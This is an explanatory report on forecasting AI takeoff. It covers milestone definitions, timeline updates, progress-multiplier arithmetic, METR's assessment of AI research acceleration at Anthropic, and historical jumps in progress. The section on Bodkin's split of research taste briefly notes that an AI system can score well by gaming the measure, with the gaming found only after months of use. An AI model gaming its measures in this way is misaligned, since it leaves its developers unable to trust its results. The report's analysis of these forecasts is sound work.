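- A superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not choosing them.
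- A superhuman AI researcher does the best human researcher's whole job, with the same advantages in speed and number.
- A superintelligent AI researcher also has those advantages, and its lead in skill over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median one.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

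These are high bars. For example, a company with 100 researchers would have 3,000 copies of the superhuman coder, each working 30 times as fast as the company's top human coder. Together, they would be equivalent to 90,000 top coders.

### Five milestones in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) dropped the 30-fold requirements and added a milestone for general ability. Its definitions rely on "research taste", skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

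| Milestone | Definition | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Fully automates an AI project's coding, replacing its entire coding staff | In today's project, using 5% of the computing power, AC without human coders keeps work going as fast as human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI research, making all human researchers obsolete | Using 1% of the computing power, it has the research taste of a human staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher; it must also be an AC |
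| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Leads the project's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers | The gaps are in standard deviations; it has the same computing limits as SAR and must also be an AC |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the top human experts at almost every cognitive task | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
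| Superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could automate the same 95% of jobs at that higher level |

A TED-AI only has to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. Davidson's endpoint is stricter on this point, since it requires enough computing power to replace everyone.

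The revision kept the term "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) but changed its meaning. SAR forecasts made in April 2025 refer to a much faster and larger AI workforce than those made in December.

### The choice test

"Replacing the coding staff" is still vague, so the forecasters also describe AC in terms of a choice an AI company would make. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) place AC at the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November 2026, the group had a similar test for SAR, which is met when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

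This choice test compares AI working alone with people working alone, so it doesn't show whether people still add anything to what AI can do, and they might add a great deal. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI will be making coding about 20 times as fast when AC arrives, while the full model's figure is 32.

Suppose human coders without AI work at a speed of 1. At the AC threshold, AI without human coders also works at a speed of 1, but by Kokotajlo's figure the two together work at a speed of 20. A company that dismissed its coders then would lose 95% of its coding speed. The loss could be this large if AI were excellent at most coding tasks but very inefficient at a few that people do easily. Full automation in the ordinary sense, where people contribute nothing, would come later.

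No company has run the test, and none is likely to, because it would have to take AI away from one team and people away from another, then give both time to adapt. Asking managers whether they would give up the AI or the people is easier, but their answers would also reflect how disruptive the switch would be. Engineers who have built their workflow around AI might refuse to give it up long before it could replace them.

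The forecasters therefore estimate the date indirectly, from how much AI speeds up coding today. Their simple model assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold speedup of 20. The speedup minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

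The forecast date for AC depends heavily on the starting speedup. A METR study found a speedup of at most 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which the forecasters thought was probably too high. With the other two inputs unchanged, a starting speedup of 1.2 puts AC in May 2029, and a speedup of 4 puts it in September 2027.

### Distance in human gaps

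For SIAR and ASI, matching people is not enough, and the definitions need a unit for how far ahead the AI must be. They use the differences between people. To place an AI on this scale, the AI Futures Project imagines an endless supply of researchers produced by the same process as the real staff, finds the percentile the AI would occupy among them, and converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. The AI is an SIAR when

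SIAR − top researcher = 2 × (top researcher − median researcher)

The median is zero on this scale, so an SIAR must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations up, the SIAR is at about 9.3. On a bell curve, only about one researcher in 10^20 would be that good, and 10^20 is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived.

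Converting ranks to standard deviations avoids having to choose a scale for skill. Without such a rule, "twice the gap" can mean very different things. Suppose a median proofreader catches 95% of errors and the best catches 99%. If skill is measured by the percentage caught, an AI ahead of the best by twice that gap would catch 107%, which is impossible. If skill is measured by the ratio of missed errors, the best proofreader misses a fifth as many as the median one, and an AI ahead of the best by twice that gap would miss a twenty-fifth as many as the best, or one error in 2,500.

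*Takeoff Forecast* had the same difficulty. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured gaps in doublings of skill. They described the SIAR's lead over the top researcher both as twice the top researcher's lead over the median and as two doublings more than that lead, which are usually different amounts. If the top researcher is eight times as skilled as the median, a lead of three doublings, the SIAR is 64 times as skilled as the top researcher under the first description and 32 times under the second.

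The newer method also has a weakness, because nobody can observe ranks beyond the best human. It assumes that a bell curve fitted to real people is still meaningful at one in 10^20. The bar also depends on how many people a company employs. If the best researcher is only one in a hundred, an SIAR needs about 7 standard deviations instead of 9.3, even though the median researcher is just as good. For ASI, the AI Futures Project addresses this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the relevant profession. This makes the population the same for every task, but the comparison is no longer with any real profession.

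### One forecast between different marks

*Takeoff Forecast* gives a median date for each of its milestones, assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The table shows the months between each pair of milestones.

| Starting from | To superhuman AI researcher (July 2027) | To superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027) | To superintelligence (April 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (March 2027) | 4 | 8 | 13 |
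| Superhuman AI researcher | – | 4 | 9 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | – | – | 5 |

So the same forecast gives a takeoff of 13 months if measured from automated coding, or 5 months if measured from superintelligent research. These figures come from subtracting median dates, which only approximates the median interval but is close enough here. The story in *AI 2027* is faster than the forecast, reaching superintelligence in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. Its writers have had to explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

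The three steps take four, four and five months in the forecast, but they would take people very different amounts of time without AI's help or more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for that case are 4 years for the first step (if it takes any time at all), 19 for the second and 95 for the third. The forecast's intervals are similar only because it assumes AI speeds up research more and more. The 95-year estimate is extremely uncertain, with an 80% range from 2.4 to a million years.

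### What the intervals come to

In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave two sets of probabilities for the time from AC to ASI. He got the first from the AI Futures Project's model with his own inputs, and the second by adjusting those results using his judgment.

| AC to ASI in less than | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustments move the median from more than three years to less than three. Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take time to start, so they affect the three-year figure more than the one-year figure. He also thought that a project with abundant AI labor could turn to research that needs less computing power.

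The results vary so widely because successive doublings of research speed can get either shorter or longer in the model. AI's research taste improves, which speeds up research, but new ideas also get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *AI 2027*'s forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, with only taste improving, each takes 1.2 times as long, though doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the first ratio and 45 at the second. Growth in computing power shortens both times.

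The group revised its forecasts more than once during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Because the shifts were similar, the time between the two milestones hardly changed, and the update mostly affected timelines.

In August the AI Futures Project also changed the model's takeoff. Software improvements now make the AI better only after a new training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, also adjusted the simulated times from AC to TED-AI by hand. To account for automated hardware research, he gave each simulation a maximum length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A simulated takeoff of 20 years therefore had a 50% chance of being cut to five years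 or less. To account for unknown delays, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These are reasonable ways to express a hunch, but both tails of his distribution therefore come partly from rules he chose.

The November forecasts came after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, the median forecast for AC, an easier milestone than SAR, had been January 2030 for Lifland, January 2029 for Halstead and November 2027 for Kokotajlo.

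Not all of their methods put SAR in 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste put it in July or September 2027, while extending the speedups that staff report put it in mid-2028. The full model put it in February 2027 when the forecasters kept only simulations that matched METR's estimate for November, and later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup in May.

These probabilities don't determine the interval between SAR and TED-AI. If TED-AI arrives in December 2027, it could come eleven months after SAR or one month after it. To forecast takeoff speed, a forecaster has to give the interval directly, as Lifland did in 2025.

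Other forecasters are less confident about the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of SAR in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

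### Two kinds of research taste

The model treats research taste as a single skill. In November 2026, Ron Bodkin split it into transfer and validity in a LessWrong post, *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing*. In Bodkin's model, AI researchers try ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. Transfer is the share of the small-scale gain that remains at full scale. Validity is how well the measured gain reflects what the researchers want, such as a more useful or more inventive model.

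Transfer is easy to supervise, because the large run shows whether the prediction was right. Validity is much harder, because a system can score well by gaming the measure, and detecting this may take months of real-world use. Bodkin therefore assumes that AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Project's model, but that its taste for validity improves by only 0.5.

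With these settings, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. The slower rate is a sixth of the faster one, but the delay is only 20 months because AI still speeds up the rest of the research, and each calendar year eventually brings as much progress as several years at the 2025 pace.

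Bodkin's result is only as reliable as the 0.5, which is an assumption. But the split shows how a measurement of research taste could mislead. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. If Bodkin is right, AI should reach human level on those tasks first, so parity on them is weak evidence of how far away SAR is.

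### Does the chain hold together?

The P-Zero results also raise the possibility that AI will match human researchers' taste before it can replace human coders. SAR still couldn't come before AC, because an SAR must by definition also be an AC. If coding were the last skill to arrive, the interval between the two milestones would be zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. A short interval between AC and SAR can therefore mean either that AI improved very quickly or that it learned the skills in a different order.

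The definitions don't fix the order of every milestone. An SIAR could arrive before or after a TED-AI. An AI could also pass TED-AI's test of 95% of remote jobs without being an SAR, since AI research jobs are a tiny fraction of remote jobs and could all fall within the other 5%.

Observers might also struggle to tell when AI research is fully automated. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* criticizes *AI 2027* for giving too little detail about which activities make up AI research and which abilities they require. Without a list, a company could believe it had automated everything and then discover an undocumented task that its staff had still been doing, perhaps judging whether a result matters.

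The weakest step in the model is the one from AI research to other skills. The model simulates coding and research taste, then converts the result into general ability by a rule that the AI Futures Project itself calls "very rough". The interval from SAR to TED-AI therefore depends heavily on how closely other skills follow research skill, and there are plausible arguments in both directions. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* points out that AI companies constantly try to automate their own research and have much less reason to work on other jobs. AI research might then be automated gradually, while neglected abilities improve quickly once companies start working on them. Bodkin cites the opposite argument, that most of the data needed for superintelligence outside coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy. In that case, even an SAR that was very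 good at research could exist for some time before a TED-AI.

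## How many times faster AI makes AI research

The AI Futures Project's milestones follow one another quickly because its forecasters expect AI to speed up the research that leads from each to the next. The progress multiplier measures that speedup:

progress multiplier = pace of AI progress with AI's help ÷ pace there would be without it

At a multiplier of 2, one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought without AI. This measure doesn't require a definition of human-level AI, and it applies well before such AI exists. Its weakness is that the leading AI companies all use AI, so nobody can observe how much they would achieve without it.

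### Four quantities called "2x"

Someone who says that AI has made research twice as fast may mean any of four things:

- Code output is the amount of code each person produces.
- Coding speed is the amount of code a person produces per hour of coding.
- Labor uplift is how many times more productive AI makes researchers across their whole job.
- The progress multiplier is how many times faster the AI systems themselves improve.

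Programmers who code twice as fast but spend half as long coding produce the same amount of code. If researchers become ten times as productive but have to wait for computers to run their experiments, their company's models may improve only a little faster than before.

Labor uplift can also be serial or parallel. Serial uplift of ten is as useful as every researcher doing everything ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares it to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Parallel uplift of ten is as useful as having ten times as many researchers, which is less useful because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. When Anthropic published a survey in which its staff reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the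 company to state its own view in precise terms, such as "serial labor acceleration".

### Why a large coding speedup can have a small effect

Suppose a project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding 20 times as fast, the project takes 21 hours instead of 40, and researchers finish 1.9 times as many projects. Instantaneous coding would only double their output. In general, if coding takes a share s of working time and becomes k times as fast,

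labor uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

This formula assumes that research always needs coding and other work in the same proportions, but researchers can change the mix. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. If extra experiments can partly make up for a shortage of other work, faster coding speeds up research more than the formula predicts. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics, allows for this substitution and gives an uplift of k^s, or about 4.5 in the example. A 20-fold coding speedup therefore makes research either 1.9 or 4.5 times faster, depending on how well additional code can substitute for other work.

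### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate labor uplift, though Kwa gives the base period as 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. The calculation uses a formula that covers both cases above:

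labor uplift = [s·k^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can replace other work. The formula is the bottleneck formula when σ is 0 and becomes Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code output.

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
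| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Labor uplift hardly changes from row to row, although the coding speedup varies more than fivefold. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should have shifted time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code in less time would require an extremely large speedup, and researchers would have many more hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they should have shifted time toward coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the extra code. The uplift estimates are similar partly by chance, because uplift depends least on σ when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is very close to the reported eightfold increase.

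With σ at 0, the strict bottleneck formula can't produce an eightfold rise in code. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding would at most double their code, because they would have no use for more. Either research is more flexible than the formula assumes, or people are writing a lot of code that does little for research.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. AI may use more lines than a person for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' finished work contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as code to diagram the dependencies between tasks in a project, and some may write more code just because it has become fun. AI may also help less with the code that matters most. Correcting for this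 alone gives an uplift of 2.33–2.66, and also correcting for longer code reduces it to 1.84–2.08.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Moderate corrections change the answer. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary, and half of what remains after trimming is worthless, useful output has risen about 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. But Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with coding is surely too pessimistic. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

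### From labor to progress

More productive researchers still need computers to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of about 3.5.

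Cotra also accounts for the fact that AI's help with research directly speeds up only the software part of effective compute, not the growth in training compute. If better software supplies half of ordinary progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If it supplies two-thirds, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2–3 and then assumes that labor and computers for experiments contribute equally to software research. Under that assumption, labor uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or roughly 4–9.

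These calculations turn the same eightfold rise in code into very different multipliers:

| Quantity | Times its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Code output | 8 |
| Coding speed | 4–23 |
| Labor uplift | about 2.8 |
| Progress multiplier, by Greenblatt's rule | about 1.8 |
| Progress multiplier, by Cotra's steps | 1.3–1.5 |

The software speedup in the last row is the square root of 2.8, or about 1.7, and software has between half and two-thirds of the weight in overall progress.

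Cotra expects the labor requirement to rise over time. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the faster pace. She thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10 after several months of doubled progress, though she is very uncertain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates start from the work that goes into research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how fast the models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic began on August 12, 2026, ended on October 29 and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment,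 but Anthropic supplied free AI usage, which went mostly to data analysis.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published while the work was under way, said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Brinsa reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and could question the researchers who understood them, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

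Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Some retellings change this 19-month base period. AP (2026) compared the new pace with that of a year earlier, and Cotra with that of the previous twelve months.

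The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, AECI. The table gives METR's estimates of how much faster scores have risen since October 2025.

| Analysis | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there is almost no acceleration to explain, so AECI alone is weak evidence for a figure of 2. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

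METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the combined data a poorer guide to Anthropic's progress.

It is also hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. A one-time gain worth about 11 months of ordinary progress would make one year look 1.9 times as fast as usual, and the next year would look normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's newer unreleased models make that explanation less likely, and including them raised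 the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR then judged how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR attributed a majority of the acceleration to AI, "perhaps" about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic staff did not agree on a figure, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was still mostly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious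 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They also include METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI, which makes the 80% figure harder to assess than the 1.9 figure. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

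METR disclosed several other problems. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters only because a company policy can attach consequences to crossing a particular multiplier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's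 Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

METR's factor of 2 compares Anthropic's present with its past, so it includes the effects of hiring and anything else that changed. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.7. That estimate is consistent with AI contributing 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which splits the 2 into a factor of 2^0.8 (about 1.74) from AI multiplied by 2^0.2 (about 1.15) from everything else.

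"80% due to AI" has other reasonable readings. The table applies three of them to METR's doubling and to a hypothetical tenfold acceleration.

| Meaning of "80% due to AI" | Factor due to AI if progress is 2 times as fast | If progress is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale | 1.74 | 6.3 |
| AI alone would have produced 80% of the increase | 1.8 | 8.2 |
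| Without AI, 80% of the increase would disappear | 1.67 | 3.6 |

The choice of method hardly matters at METR's figure, since all three results round to 1.7 or 1.8. The uncertainty in METR's numbers is larger than that difference. With the logarithmic method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives factors of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI, and the 1.4 estimate from all developers gives 1.3. The choice matters much more at higher speeds, so a forecaster who splits a tenfold acceleration between causes needs to explain how.

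Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. That speedup requires a labor uplift of about 2.6 by Greenblatt's rule. It requires about 4 to 6 by Cotra's steps, even before easy improvements start to run out.

The 1.7 also differs slightly from a progress multiplier as defined above, because the base period already included some AI use. Anthropic says its staff used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 and coding agents from 2025. If AI had already raised the pace by 10% during the base period, the multiplier would be almost 1.9 (1.1 × 1.7).

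### Looking for the missing comparison

Researchers have tried three ways to estimate what would happen without AI: randomized trials, surveys and breaks in a trend.

A randomized trial by METR comes closest to observing how much AI speeds up research. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, though they thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools on one kind of work, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it still suggests that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

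METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, or speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were more likely to be missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too.

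Other developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts might agree to take part. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much faster developers finish a given set of tasks. Estimating the progress multiplier from that result would still require assumptions.

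Tests of AI on research problems don't establish how much AI speeds up AI research either. METR (2026) notes that most such benchmarks have no human baseline, or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work, and that their problems often differ from research at the leading companies.

Surveys are much cheaper and can cover a whole job. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median multiplier on the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed and value differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour with AI building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but the project may barely benefit.

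METR's value questions come closer to labor uplift. In one, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to replace the respondent. This measures parallel uplift, while a question about how many months the same work would have taken without AI is closer to serial uplift. METR expected the first question to produce larger answers but found no clear sign that it did, so respondents may not have distinguished between the two. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, and METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence.

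Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In a forum thread, wunan discusses November 2025 results in which heavy users reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, but doubts that the true effect was so large. By spring 2026 the average was 4x. In October, staff who answered informal polls with emoji reactions put the effect of the best internal model at about 12x. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In its review of a risk report from earlier in the year, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of such a survey because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. For comparison, *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay written shortly before Mythos was announced, estimated the serial speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

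Cotra notes that the uplift of 12 reported in October fits her estimate that doubling progress requires an uplift of about 10. The agreement supports her estimate only weakly, because she got her figure by squaring an uncertain number and the polls measured people's impressions of their own work.

One defense of surveys is that their trend may be right even if their level is wrong. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that a steady bias among Anthropic's staff would not explain why reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures mean that uplift minus one rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But some kinds of steady bias would change this growth rate a lot. If every answer was 20% too high, the true figures were about 1.04 and 3.3, and the doubling time was only about five weeks. If every answer was 25% too high, there was no speedup at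 the start, so uplift minus one began at zero and a doubling time can't be calculated.

Researchers measure trend breaks from the models' capabilities, not from self-reports. Trend breaks reflect everything that affects progress, including waits for computers and ideas that fail, so they can't show what caused a change. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the acceleration in three of its four measures of AI capability. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it. To turn a trend break into a progress multiplier, someone has to estimate AI's share separately, as METR did with its 80% figure.

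The three methods mostly measure different quantities, so their results can differ without contradicting each other, though they may seem to conflict if all are called "AI speedup". For example, AI could save developers 20% of their time on a selected set of tasks, make them feel several times as productive, and double the pace at which a company's models improve.

### Turning a multiplier into a length of time

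The length of a takeoff depends on how far apart its milestones are and how fast progress is between them. Two milestones that are four years apart at the old pace would be two years apart if progress stayed twice as fast throughout. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the gap would be between 16 months and about three years.

AI's help should grow along the way. Suppose the multiplier rises evenly from 2 to 10 as research advances through those four old-pace years.

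| Old-pace year | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 to 4 | 4.2 months |
| Second | 4 to 6 | 2.4 months |
| Third | 6 to 8 | 1.7 months |
| Fourth | 8 to 10 | 1.3 months |

The whole passage takes about 9.7 months, or 0.8 years. For a distance D in old-pace years and a multiplier that rises evenly with progress from m₀ to m₁, the formula is

calendar time = D × ln(m₁/m₀) ÷ (m₁ − m₀)

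As with Davidson's gap in effective compute, dividing the distance by the average speed gives too short a time, here 0.67 years.

Using the wrong kind of multiplier causes a much larger error. If someone took the uplift of 12 reported by Anthropic's staff as the pace of progress, they would conclude that four years of progress at the old pace would take four months. At METR's estimate of the pace in the same month, it would take two years.

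The same conversion can be run in reverse to find the multipliers a forecast assumes. In the *AI 2027* team's 2025 takeoff forecast, three steps that would take 4, 19 and 95 years without AI help take only four or five months each. Dividing the longer times by the shorter ones gives average multipliers of about 12, 57 and 228. These apply to AI systems that don't exist yet, so a measurement near 2 in late 2026 can't confirm or refute them.

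Distances in old-pace years also assume that computing power keeps growing as it used to. Suppose half of past progress came from better software and half from more training compute. If training compute stopped growing while AI doubled the pace of software research, overall progress would be no faster than before. The progress multiplier would still be 2, because the pace would have halved without AI, but four old-pace years of progress would take four years. Growth in computing power can also make research speed up by more than AI's help alone would. Kwa calculates that if computing power rose eightfold in two years while labor uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, although AI's help would account for a factor of only 2.

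## Continuity, speed and locality

A progress multiplier measures how fast AI is improving, but people who predict a "hard takeoff" often also expect AI to jump far above its earlier trend, and expect this to happen inside a single project that leaves the rest of the world behind. None of these three things implies the others. For example, if a company starts improving its models twice as fast and all its rivals do the same, it gains little lead.

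### Jumps above the trend

In discussions of takeoff, continuity is the absence of jumps far above the previous trend. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrives:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly progress on the earlier trend − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800 units, it has made 100 years of progress at its earlier rate in only five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

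AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies this method to 38 historical trends, which the researchers picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and a longer one as large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. Fifteen of the trends had at least one large jump, but only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive, though they brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

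The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Whether a jump reaches the ten-year threshold also depends on how often someone measures output. Suppose world output has been growing by 3% a year and abruptly starts doubling every three months. In annual figures, output rises 16-fold in the first year, which is 94 years of growth at the old rate, so the jump is 93 years. In monthly figures, output rises by 26% in the first month, which is less than eight years of growth at the old rate, so the jump falls short of the threshold.

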